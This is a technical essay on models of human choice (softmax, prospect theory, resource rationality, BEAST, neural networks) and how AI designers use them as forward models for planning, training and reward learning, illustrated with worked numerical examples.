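# Behavioural models of human choice as forward models in the design of AI systems

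## What a forward model of human choice is and what designers use it for

A choice model is a function that takes a description of a situation and returns a probability for each option a person in that situation could choose. The situation might be a pair of gambles, a road junction with three cars at it, or a page of search results. Economists and psychologists have proposed such theories for almost three hundred years, mainly to explain behaviour. Engineers now build these models into machines that must act around people. *Predicting Human Decision-Making* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2018) covers uses in security, negotiation, voting, games and driving.

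A choice model is a forward model when a designer uses it to predict what a person will do, given assumptions about that person's goals and beliefs. An inverse model infers a person's goals or beliefs from what they did. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, point out that a forward model can be used as part of an inverse model.

Suppose a self-driving car has to merge in front of a human driver. Its designer assumes that drivers are either defensive, braking nine times in ten when a car edges in, or aggressive, braking three times in ten. If the two kinds are equally common, the forward model gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 that this driver will brake. If the driver does brake, the inverse model applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each kind by the probability that such a driver would brake, which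 gives 0.45 for defensive and 0.15 for aggressive. The probability that the driver is defensive therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. With this update, the forward model's probability that the same driver will brake at the next merge rises from 0.6 to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

The numbers are invented, but the case is standard. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes a robot car that merges, observes the human slow down and infers a defensive driver. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives the general rule, in which the new belief about a hidden trait is proportional to the old belief times the probability that the forward model assigns to the observed action. (Dragan's forward model is a softmax rule, under which higher-reward actions are exponentially more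 likely.) Errors in the forward model therefore carry over to the inverse model. If defensive drivers really brake only half the time, the car's belief of 0.75 after one braking is too high, and the correct belief is 0.625.

### The person as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error, using a score. Three of its terms describe where a forward model is used in a machine. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward is a number that scores what happens, and the machine's task is to maximise its total over time. A transition function gives the next state, or the probabilities of possible next states, from the current state and everyone's actions.

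For two cars on a road, Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, writes the transition function as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_A(t), u_H(t)). The state x holds positions, speeds, headings and lane boundaries, u_A is the autonomous car's steering and acceleration, and u_H is the human's. The car's computer sets u_A and has no control over u_H. A choice model fills the gap. Write s for the state, a for the machine's action, h for the person's action, T for the transition function that takes both actions, and s′ for the next state:

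P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_h P(h | s, a) × T(s′ | s, a, h)

The sum runs over every action h the person might take, and P(h | s, a) is the choice model. Summing removes h and leaves a transition function with a single actor, so standard methods for planning or learning apply. A merging car's planner handles a driver who brakes six times in ten the same way it handles a wet road on which the tyres grip six times in ten. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) placed a learned model of a human player inside a game, treated its choices as "part of the dynamics", and trained their agent as if it were the only player.

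If the choice model ignores the machine's behaviour, the planner treats the person as a moving obstacle. Dragan notes that cars planned this way are overly cautious, so they never get to merge on a highway or they get stuck at four-way stops. If the choice model includes the person's response to the machine, the machine has some indirect control over the person, and the planner can find that edging over tends to open a gap. This response can be delayed. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026), the human's action depends only on the current state, so the robot influences the human one step later, through the change it has made to that state.

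### Accuracy and generalizability

Ho and Griffiths say a forward model should be accurate, meaning that it predicts well what people do in the context at hand, and generalizable, meaning that an engineer can apply it in any context where the machine will need a prediction. A model fitted to German motorway traffic might predict lane changes there very well but be useless for predicting what a driver will do at a four-way stop.

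In their account, the study of decisions has tended to gain one of these by giving up some of the other. Expected utility theory assigns a number, the utility, to each outcome and assumes that people pick the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Given the utilities, it yields a prediction in any situation. Engineers already use the same mathematics to design controllers, which helps explain why so many interactive systems assume that people are rational. From the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented systematic violations of the theory, and the field moved towards cataloguing mental shortcuts and the biases they produce. Knowing about a particular bias can improve predictions in situations like the one where it was found, but an engineer facing a new situation has little way of telling which biases apply.

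Later work fits the pattern less neatly. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory is a formula, so it extends to new gambles. It holds that losses weigh more than gains and that people distort probabilities. Ho and Griffiths report that, with human choices on more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, an unconstrained neural network predicted more accurately than all existing psychological theories. A network trained on gambles may still fail in a neighbouring domain. Resource rationality, the theory that people make the best use of limited time, attention and computation, is an attempt to regain generality by deriving mental shortcuts from those limits. None of this work had produced a finished model by 2021. Ho and Griffiths describe having to disappoint engineers who asked them for an up-to-date model of human behaviour to plug into a controller.

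I would expect generalizability to be the harder requirement for a machine's designer.

A psychologist chooses the situations in which to test a model of human choice, but a machine trained with the model creates new situations through its actions, and training steers it towards those the model scores highly. Some will score highly only because the model has no data on how people behave in them and gets them wrong. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit such errors in a model that imitates recorded play.

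### When a wrong prediction does harm

How much harm an inaccurate model does depends on how the person's goals relate to the machine's. Programs trained only with other programs have beaten expert humans at games such as Go and Dota, even though they should have struggled against unfamiliar human play. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why these programs succeeded and why the same training can fail when the machine is supposed to help.

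In both trees the machine moves left or right, and then the person moves left or right. The first game is competitive, so whatever the machine gains the person loses. The machine assumes the person will make the most damaging reply to each of its moves. It goes right because the worst outcome there is 3, which is better than the worst outcome on the left. The person then makes a mistake, and the machine gets 7. No mistake on that branch could have hurt the machine, because 3 was the minimum. A better model of the person might help the machine exploit mistakes, but it doesn't need one to guarantee itself at least 3.

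In the second game both players receive the same payoff. The machine assumes that the person will coordinate on the best outcome, so it goes left, expecting 8. The person then goes left instead of right, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. Even a sensible person can fail to coordinate with a machine. Carroll and colleagues cite programs that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand. When Carroll and colleagues tested agents with real people in a cooperative cooking game, the agents trained with a human model did better overall than those trained without one, though the advantage was smaller than in simulation.

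Assuming the worst of a partner is no remedy, since it throws away the 8. What the machine needs is a probability. For illustration, let its other move be a safe one, worth 3 whatever the person does, and let p be the chance that the person coordinates. Relying on the person is then worth, on average,

8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p,

and it beats the safe move only if 1 + 7p > 3, that is, if p is above 2/7, or about 0.29. The forward model's whole job in this game is to put p on the correct side of that line.

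| Predicted p | True p | Size of error | Machine's move | Average payoff | Best possible average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Rely on the person | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Rely on the person | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Play safe | 3.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |

Predicting 0.9 when the truth is 0.6 does no harm, because both numbers lead to the same move. Predicting 0.35 when the truth is 0.2 leads to the wrong decision, even though the error is half as large. In the last row, the machine instead underestimates its partner, and this error does the most harm of the three.

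In operations research, the last column is called decision error. It is the cost of the decision that a prediction leads to, minus the lowest cost available to someone who knew the truth. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) proposed judging predictions by this error. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) illustrates it with two roads, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost varies with conditions. Of two lines that predict the varying cost, the one that fits the data much better puts the point for switching roads at 4 on the scale of conditions, when it should be near 1. The other puts it in about the right place and yields near-optimal choices. Liu also concludes that observations near the switching point are far more useful than observations where the decision is already clear.

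A designer who will reuse a model across many decisions still has reason to want accurate probabilities, because a model tuned to one threshold may be wrong at another. If the safe move is worth 6 instead of 3, the threshold rises to 5/7, about 0.71. The prediction of 0.9, which was harmless at the lower threshold, now leads the machine to give up a certain 6 for an average of 5.2.

### Planning, training and choosing what to show

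Designers use forward models in three main ways. The first is planning, in which the machine uses the model while it acts to predict how people will respond to each possible move, then picks the move with the best predicted result. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the car merges in front of a human driver to get that driver to slow down. This manoeuvre came out of the optimization once the planner contained a model of how drivers respond, without anyone programming it as a signal.

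Designers also use forward models earlier, during training. Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than real people can safely or cheaply provide, so a simulated person takes their place. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, ran 40,000 steps of simulated driving for each training run and 100,000 steps of a task in which a robot takes an object from a human hand. They tested whether more realistic simulated people produced better robots. No measure of realism consistently predicted the best training partner across the two tasks. Three learned driver models had crash rates between 45 and 63 per cent, far higher than on real motorways, yet some of the policies trained against them did better than policies trained against smoother, more lifelike traffic. Drivers that accelerated and steered at random were poor training partners, so the difficulty of the traffic alone does not explain the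 result.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier, similar finding for machines that learn models of physical systems. Engineers train such a model to predict well and then use it for control, but good prediction does not guarantee good control. The same problem arises for models of people when designers treat the person as part of the transition function. However, Jiang and colleagues tested their policies only against other simulated people, so their experiment does not show which training partner would best prepare a robot for real people.

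The remaining use is choosing which options, prices, hints or advice to show people, given how they will probably respond. Sadigh describes a ride service that offers passengers several autonomous rides at different prices and delays. The designers first learn how passengers trade money against time, then set the prices so that the passengers' choices, together with those of ordinary drivers looking for the quickest road, reduce congestion. Here the forward model has to predict how choices shift when the offers change, which a model that only reproduces how often passengers picked each ride at last month's prices cannot do.

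## Choice models derived from theory

A designer who has no data on a new situation can still get a forward model from theory, but must estimate the free parameters (a few numbers in the model's formula) from other data or guess them. Theories differ mainly in whether they explain mistaken choices as random error, as a skewed view of gains, losses and probabilities, or as a result of saving time and thought.

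### Expected utility with random error

People do not always take the option with the highest expected utility, so modellers add the softmax choice rule, which robotics researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. If V_i is the value of option i, the probability that a person chooses it is

P(i) = exp(βV_i) / Σ_j exp(βV_j)

The sum is over all options j. The inputs are the options, their possible outcomes with probabilities, and a utility for each outcome. The free parameters are beta and the parameters of the utility function.

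Beta, the sensitivity, sets how reliably people pick the better option. With two options the rule reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_1 − V_2))), so only the difference in value matters. Suppose one option is worth 20 more than the other. At a beta of 0, people guess and pick the better option 50 per cent of the time. They pick it 55 per cent of the time at 0.01, 88 per cent at 0.1, and almost always at 0.5. If beta stays at 0.1 but the difference shrinks to 1, they pick it only 52 per cent of the time. The rule therefore predicts many mistakes when the options are close in value and few when they are far apart, which is plausible for a lot of everyday behaviour. Beta depends on the units of value, so a modeller who switches from dollars to cents has to divide it by 100 to keep the same predictions.

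Engineers default to this rule partly because it adds only one number to the mathematics they already use. ASU RISE Lab, a robotics group, attributes the rule's popularity to this simplicity and to its relaxing the assumption of perfect rationality. The rule is also easy to fit. McFadden (1976) explains in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that when an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, the measure of fit that the computer maximises has a single peak, so an efficient program can find it. For a rival model with normally distributed errors, McFadden judged the calculation elementary with three options, demanding with four or five, and impractical beyond that.

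There are also theoretical arguments for the softmax rule, some of which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects. The rule is the most random distribution that matches certain facts about observed behaviour, so using it adds no further assumptions. It also follows from a model in which people spend energy finding out which option is best. The oldest argument comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, and it leads to the rule's best-known defect.

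### Near-duplicate options

Dividing the softmax probability of option i by that of option j gives exp(β(V_i − V_j)), which does not depend on any other option. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to Rodríguez's lecture notes, Luce derived the softmax formula from this property in 1959.

*Nested logit* (Bierlaire) works through the standard counterexample, in which a commuter chooses between a car and a bus that take equally long. If only travel time matters, each gets half the trips. If some of the buses are red and the others blue, a softmax rule that treats the colours as separate options gives a third of the trips to each colour and a third to the car, so the total bus share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 even though travel times are unchanged. The nested logit model corrects this by grouping the buses, so that the commuter in effect chooses first between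 car and bus and then between colours. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) calls the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposes a model without it.

The problem is worse for a robot, because its options are often paths through space, and between any two paths there are endlessly many similar ones. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this with people recruited online, who chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on the left and one on the right, 47.5 per cent went left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more good routes on the right, close to the original one. From the first group's preferences, the softmax rule predicts that 23 per cent of this second group would go left, but 41 per cent did.

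Bobu and colleagues proposed a model that divides each path's softmax score by a measure of how many similar paths there are. It predicted that the share would stay at 47.5 per cent. The second group had only 37 people, so its result is compatible with a true share of about 26 to 56 per cent. That is enough to reject the softmax prediction but not to show that extra routes have no effect. Unlike the softmax model, the new model requires the designer to decide which features make two paths similar and how close those features must be.

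Near-duplicates also cause problems in chatbot training, for a different reason. Developers show annotators two answers at a time, ask which is better, and fit a reward to each answer by assuming that annotators follow the softmax rule for pairs. This is an inverse model, known as the Bradley–Terry model. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that adding near-copies of an answer can substantially change the rewards that the standard method learns. With a single annotator and plenty of comparisons, the method recovers the true rewards. When annotators disagree, it ranks answers by their average win rate, which depends on the other answers they are compared with.

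Suppose answer A beats B in 60 per cent of comparisons and C in 65 per cent, while B beats C in 80 per cent. A's average win rate is 62.5 per cent and B's is 60. Adding a near-copy of C raises A's average to 63.3 per cent and B's to 66.7, so B now ranks first even though nobody's preferences have changed. Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others in the data. In a trial on one prompt, with language models as the annotators, near-copies changed the rewards much less under this method than under the standard one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, treats robustness to near-copies as a natural first benchmark for reward learning, since the answers a chatbot generates tend to cluster around a few types.

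### Prospect theory

Random error also cannot explain why most people would choose the worse of two options, because at any beta above zero the softmax rule gives the more valuable one more than half of the choices. Economists can sometimes reconcile such choices with the theory by changing the utilities. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, turning down a favourable gamble may be rational. But Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, judged the asymmetry between people's reactions to gains and to losses far too extreme for this explanation.

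Prospect theory keeps the weighted sum of expected utility and changes both of its ingredients. Outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the status quo, and not as levels of wealth. The value of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^α if x is a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α if x is a loss.

With α below 1, each further dollar matters less than the last. With λ above 1, a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, which is loss aversion. A weighting function then replaces each probability p:

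w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is below 1, the weighting function raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains, 0.61, a 5 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.13 and a 95 per cent chance gets 0.79.

If a gamble has several possible gains, the 1992 version of the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities. The weight of winning $50 is w(chance of winning at least $50) minus w(chance of winning more than $50). The original 1979 version transformed each probability separately, which could make a gamble look better than another that was at least as good in every respect. Both methods give the same weights for a gamble with one gain and one loss.

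The inputs are the same as for expected utility, plus the reference point. The free parameters are α (which can differ between gains and losses), λ, and separate values of γ for gains and losses. Ho and Griffiths convert the resulting value into choice probabilities with the softmax rule, which adds β as a free parameter and reintroduces the problem of near-duplicates.

### One gamble under both models

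Take a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of winning 100 and a 50 per cent chance of losing 60, which a person can accept or turn down for nothing. If utility equals money, its expected utility is

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = +20.

Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters are 0.88 for α, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 and 0.69 for the γ of gains and losses. With these, the win has a value of 57.5 and a weight of 0.421, and the loss has a value of −82.6 and a weight of 0.454. The gamble's prospect value is

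0.421 × 57.5 − 0.454 × 82.6 ≈ −13.

Both models assign a value of 0 to turning down the gamble. With beta at 0.1, the softmax rule predicts that 88 per cent of people will accept it under expected utility and 21 per cent under prospect theory.

The two models share one beta here only for illustration. They measure value on different scales (winning 100 is worth 100 in the first model and 57.5 in the second), so a modeller would fit a separate beta to each. For any positive betas, the first model still predicts that most people accept, and the second that most refuse.

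Nearly all of this disagreement comes from loss aversion. If λ is set to 1 and everything else stays the same, the prospect value becomes +7.5. Keeping λ at 2.25 but replacing the weights with the true probabilities gives −12.5, hardly different from before. The weighting function would matter much more in a gamble with long odds.

### How well prospect theory predicts

The median parameters come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. In three one-hour sessions, each student chose repeatedly between a gamble and a range of sure amounts, until Tversky and Kahneman could pin down the sure amount that the student found as good as the gamble. The medians for four of the gambles give the theory's most distinctive prediction:

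| Gamble | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Win $100 | Worth $14 (expected value $5) | Worth $78 (expected value $95) |
| Lose $100 | As bad as losing $8 (expected loss $5) | As bad as losing $84 (expected loss $95) |

People overpay for small chances of a large gain and for protection against unlikely losses, which is why both lotteries and insurance sell. They accept less than the expected value of a likely gain, and they gamble to avoid a likely loss. In one study of 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

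The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern. In separate questions, students said how much they would need to be able to win, at even odds, to make up for a possible loss. Their median answers were about twice the loss, while the formula with the median parameters gives a ratio of about 2.7. Each parameter is the median of 25 separate fits, so the medians together may not describe a typical student. Individual answers were also noisy, and the correlation between a student's valuations of the same gamble in different sessions averaged only 0.55.

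For a designer, the largest gap in the theory is the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that no formal theory of framing exists, so the modeller has to choose the point from which gains and losses are measured. A route that takes 25 minutes is a loss to a driver who expected 20 and a gain to one who expected 30, and with λ at 2.25 the choice between these readings can easily reverse a prediction. An experimenter sets the reference point by writing "win" or "lose" on the screen, but a navigation system has to estimate it. Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that the decision weights change with the wording of a gamble and with the number and spacing of its outcomes.

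Even the definition of loss aversion is still in dispute. *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026) aims to resolve ambiguities in the competing definitions, and Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, identify technical restrictions on using the value function to represent loss aversion at the reference point. One difficulty is that the loss-aversion coefficient λ depends on the unit of money unless the exponents for gains and losses are equal, as they were in Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates. If α is 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a λ of 2.25 in dollars becomes 1.42 in cents.

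People still use the theory, and some robots now plan with it. It predicts refusals that expected utility with random error cannot, but it needs a few more parameters. It doesn't explain why people would weigh losses and probabilities in this way.

Tversky and Kahneman rejected the explanation that people depart from expected utility because careful thinking takes effort. If that were the reason, large rewards should make the departures disappear. In an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata, students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. At the highest stakes, they still priced a 5 per cent chance of a prize at three times its expected value, on average.

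### Thinking as a series of costly steps

Resource rationality also starts from the fact that thinking uses limited resources, but it assumes that people use those resources well, not that they are lazy. Ho and Griffiths explain how to turn this idea into a forward model. A Markov decision process is a decision problem with states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a meta-level Markov decision process, the state is what the person currently believes about the options. The actions are computations, such as recalling how a snack tastes, and a final action that stops the thinking and takes the option that looks best. Each computation carries a penalty, which is subtracted from the reward. The policy with the highest expected total reward predicts what the person will choose, how long the choice will take and what information the person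 will look for. Interface designers may care about the last two predictions as much as the first. The model's inputs are the options, the person's initial beliefs, the possible computations and their penalties.

Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, built such a model of where people look when they choose between snacks. It works like this:

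1. The person begins with the same belief about every snack, a bell curve centred on what she takes to be a typical value.
2. In each step of a tenth of a second, she looks at one snack and receives a noisy sample of how much she would like it.
3. She updates her estimate for that snack by Bayes' rule. Her estimates for the others stay as they were.
4. She pays a small cost for the sample, and an extra cost if she moved her eyes to a different snack.
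5. She either looks again or stops and takes the snack with the highest estimate. Her payoff is the value of that snack minus all the costs.

The update in step 3 is a weighted average. Let μ be the current estimate and τ its precision, which is one divided by the variance. After a sample x with noise of standard deviation σ,

new μ = (τμ + x/σ²) / (τ + 1/σ²), and new τ = τ + 1/σ².

The fitted noise was 2.6 standard deviations of the snack values, so a single sample changes an estimate only slightly. If the estimate starts at 0 with a precision of 1, a sample of +2 moves it to about 0.26. The fitted penalty for each sample was about 0.004 in the same units, and moving the eyes added another 0.010.

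A sample is only worth taking if it might change the decision, so the best policy is to look at snacks whose values are uncertain and which are still candidates for the final choice. With three snacks, that means focusing on the two that seem best and neglecting the third. The better snack deserves no special attention when there are only two, because both are always candidates.

Callaway and colleagues compared the model with data from two earlier experiments, one with pairs of snacks and one with triples. Each participant had rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices while a camera tracked their eyes. The model has five free parameters: the noise, the two costs, a bias in the initial belief, and a softmax beta for randomness in where people look. Callaway and colleagues fitted one set of values to the even-numbered trials of both experiments and tested it on the odd-numbered ones.

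Many of the predictions held. When choosing among three snacks, people looked at the worst one about as often as chance early in a trial and less often as it went on, as expected if their estimates were improving. After looking at two snacks, they were more likely to look back at the first instead of looking at the third if they had rated the first highly. Individual looks were longer with two snacks than with three, and the model reproduced this with the same parameters.

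However, the model spends too long on difficult choices among three snacks, and with two it chooses after a single look more often than people do. It also understates how often people choosing between two snacks take the one they looked at last. An older model matched some of the patterns better, but it draws its looks from the recorded ones, which almost guarantees that match. Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch (2021), in *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior*, independently derived an optimal policy for a similar problem and found that it reproduces people's bias towards choosing what they look at longest.

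### Why imagine the worst

Resource rationality may also explain why people dwell on extreme outcomes. Ho and Griffiths report that when someone estimates an option's expected utility from a few imagined outcomes, concentrating on the extreme ones can minimise the variance of the estimate, though it adds some bias.

For example, suppose a gamble pays 5 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01. Its expected value is about −5, so a person who cares only about the average should refuse. But if she has time to imagine only three outcomes, and each comes to mind with its true probability, there is a 97 per cent chance that she never thinks of the loss and accepts.

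Suppose instead that outcomes come to mind in proportion to their probability times their size. The loss now comes to mind about two times in three. To correct for this, the more an outcome is over-represented, the less weight she gives it. Every imagined loss then counts as −15 and every imagined win as +15, so she refuses if at least two of the three are losses. This happens 74 per cent of the time, so her chance of deciding correctly rises from 3 per cent to 74 per cent, though she still imagines only three outcomes.

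The correction in this example is exact, so the estimate is right on average. A person who has to work out the correction from the same three samples will be somewhat off, and this is where the bias comes from. The result looks like prospect theory's overweighting of small probabilities, but here it follows from a limit on how many outcomes a person can consider. (BEAST, a psychological model whose name stands for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, also has people imagine a few outcomes, which they combine with the expected value.)

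### Inferring how long someone thought

Writing out every possible computation is feasible for a choice between snacks but not for chess. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) instead assume that people run some standard search algorithm. They then infer from people's choices how long the algorithm ran.

One criticism of the softmax rule is that its probabilities depend on how good an option is, but not on how hard it is to find that out. For example, someone in a maze might prefer an orange star to a blue one and head for it when both are easy to reach. In another maze, the route to the orange star is just as short but harder to work out, so she goes to the blue one. A softmax model makes the same prediction for both mazes.

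In the latent inference budget model, k is the number of steps for which a person searches before acting. The probability of action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = Σ_k P(k) × P_k(a | s)

Here P_k is the choice rule of someone who stops after k steps, and P(k) is how common that budget is in a group of people. The free parameters are these budget probabilities, one set for each group, and any unknown rewards. For most algorithms the sum would take a lot of computation, so Jacob and colleagues use only anytime algorithms, which can stop after any step with a usable answer. A single run to the longest budget then also yields the answers for all the shorter ones.

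They tested the model on three tasks. In the mazes, it had to predict the next move of simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The language task used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes one of three colours and another has to pick it out. A speaker with a budget of zero uses the literal colour word, and one with a larger budget considers how a listener would interpret the word. In chess, the model had to predict a human player's next move.

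| Task | Rival model | Rival's accuracy | Budget model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, simulated agents | Softmax | 20% | 44% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | Softmax | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | Softmax | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | Search with a fitted exploration setting | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Chess, grouped by time limit | Search with a fitted exploration setting | 43.61% | 44.15% |

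The only large gain is in the mazes, where Jacob and colleagues generated the agents from their own model. That result confirms that the fitting procedure works but provides no evidence about people. The gains with real people are at most about half a percentage point, and in one comparison the softmax model did better.

The inferred budgets are more interesting than the accuracy. Inferred searches were longer for stronger chess players, and for players who faced stronger opponents or had more time on the clock. In the colour game, the weakest players were inferred to be purely literal speakers and the stronger ones a mixture. A machine could use such an estimate to distinguish a person who doesn't want the orange star from one who hasn't found the way to it, and give the second person a hint.

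### Can costs explain anything?

A critic can object that resource rationality fits every possible behaviour and so predicts nothing. A modeller can make any behaviour optimal by assuming that the line of thought the person followed took no effort and that every other line would have taken a prohibitive amount.

Defenders can answer that the same is true of utilities, and that in both cases the modeller has to estimate them from one set of choices and then predict another. Callaway and colleagues fitted a single set of costs to half of the trials and used it to predict the other half, for choices between two snacks and among three. The model's errors count in its favour here, because they show that its five parameters could not fit everything people did. The chess result also helps, because the budgets that Jacob and colleagues inferred were larger in slower games, even though their model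 did not link a player's budget to the time on the clock.

This answers the objection for models that someone has tested in this way, but not for the theory as a whole. The choices of the students in Beijing are still hard for the theory to explain. If people overvalue long shots because the effort of considering each outcome leads them to consider too few, then a prize worth months of income should make them think more and reduce the distortion. A defender could reply that people have a fixed capacity for considering outcomes, whatever the prize. But without independent evidence of how large that capacity is, this reply is the kind of adjustment the critic objected to.

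Designers face the same problem whenever they apply a model to a new task. The costs that Callaway and colleagues estimated for choices between two snacks carried over to choices among three, but there is little reason to expect a glance at a snack to have the same cost as a driver's glance in the mirror at 100 kilometres an hour.

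## Choice models learned from data, with and without theory

With enough recorded choices, a designer can let a computer find the formula. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, did this for choices between two gambles, A and B, with neural networks. A neural network is a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights, and with the right weights it can come close to almost any function. Training is the search for those weights:

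1. The researcher writes each choice problem as a list of numbers, which are the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles.
2. The network turns the list into a number between 0 and 1, its prediction of the share of people who choose A.
3. The computer subtracts the share who really chose A and squares the difference. The average of these squares over all problems is the mean squared error.
4. The computer changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then goes back to step 2, many thousands of times.
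5. The researcher measures the error on problems that played no part in training.

If the network predicts that 70 per cent of people will choose A and 60 per cent do, the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 therefore corresponds to a typical error of about ten percentage points.

### Why small datasets favour theory

The error that a researcher should expect on new problems has three parts:

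expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because the model's formula cannot represent the true relationship. Variance measures how much the predictions would change if the model were fitted to a different sample. Noise is the randomness in the observed choices, which no model can predict.

Suppose 60 per cent of all people would choose A in some problem, but the researcher asks only 16 people, once each. The observed share will typically be about 12 points off. A network with thousands of weights can fit this sampling error as easily as it fits real tendencies, which makes its predictions for other problems worse. Prospect theory has only a handful of parameters, so it can fit little of the error. Its predictions therefore have much less variance than the network's, though more bias.

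An invented example shows how more training data can shift the advantage from the theory to the network. Excluding noise, which is the same for both, the theory's error is 0.010 + 0.05/n and the network's is 0.001 + 4/n, where n is the number of problems in the training data. With 100 problems, the theory's error is 0.0105 and the network's is 0.041. The errors are equal at about 440 problems. With 10,000, the network's error is 0.0014, while the theory's is still about 0.010.

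For most of the field's history, researchers had far less data than the crossing point. Peterson and colleagues note that influential papers used a few dozen problems and that the largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. In a 2024 review, Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths identify scarce data as the bottleneck for choice models of this kind.

### BEAST

The theory that did best in this period was BEAST. Erev, Ert and colleagues, in *From anomalies to forecasts*, start from the fact that people's departures from rational choice sometimes contradict each other. People give rare events too much weight when they decide once from a description, and too little when they rely on experience. BEAST is an attempt to cover both with one process, and it has no weighting function. A simulated person goes through these steps:

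1. She works out the difference between the expected values of A and B. If she doesn't know the probabilities, she uses her best estimate.
2. She imagines one, two or three outcomes of each option, using one of four mental tools each time.
3. She averages the imagined outcomes of each option and takes the difference.
4. She adds the two differences and a random error, and picks A if the total is above zero.

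As Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, write it, she prefers A if

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

where BEV is the best estimate of an option's expected value, ST is the average of the outcomes from the sampling tools, and e is the error, which follows a bell curve.

Suppose option A pays 3 for certain, and option B pays 32 with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise nothing. B's expected value is 3.2, slightly better than A's. Most of the mental tools nevertheless favour A:

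| Mental tool | How it produces an outcome | What it favours here |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Draws with the true probabilities | A, nine times in ten |
| Equal weighting | Draws as if all outcomes were equally likely | A or B, half the time each |
| Sign | Keeps only whether the outcome is a gain, a loss or zero | A, nine times in ten |
| Pessimism | Takes the worst outcome, under certain conditions | A, always |

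If someone imagines two outcomes of B and both are zero, the tools give A an advantage of 3, or 2.8 after subtracting B's small lead in expected value. With an error whose standard deviation is 3.5, she chooses A 79 per cent of the time. Someone else who uses equal weighting once and imagines the 32 would almost certainly choose B.

The model's prediction is the share of a large simulated population that chooses A. The simulated people differ in how large their errors are, how many outcomes they imagine and how strongly they lean towards the biased tools. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) runs 1,500 simulated people through each problem and reports settings that include a maximum of three imagined outcomes and a maximum error of 7. The model needs four parameters for choices without feedback, one more for feedback and another for unknown probabilities.

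BEAST does not explain why people would use these four tools, so it will not satisfy a critic who finds resource rationality too flexible. The argument for it is that it predicts well with one fixed set of parameters for everybody.

### The prediction competitions

In the Choice Prediction Competitions of 2015 and 2018, researchers submitted models before the organisers released the choices to be predicted. The problems came from a single large space of gambles that includes 14 classic anomalies, such as loss aversion and the overweighting of rare events. Every team could see the organisers' baseline model, BEAST.

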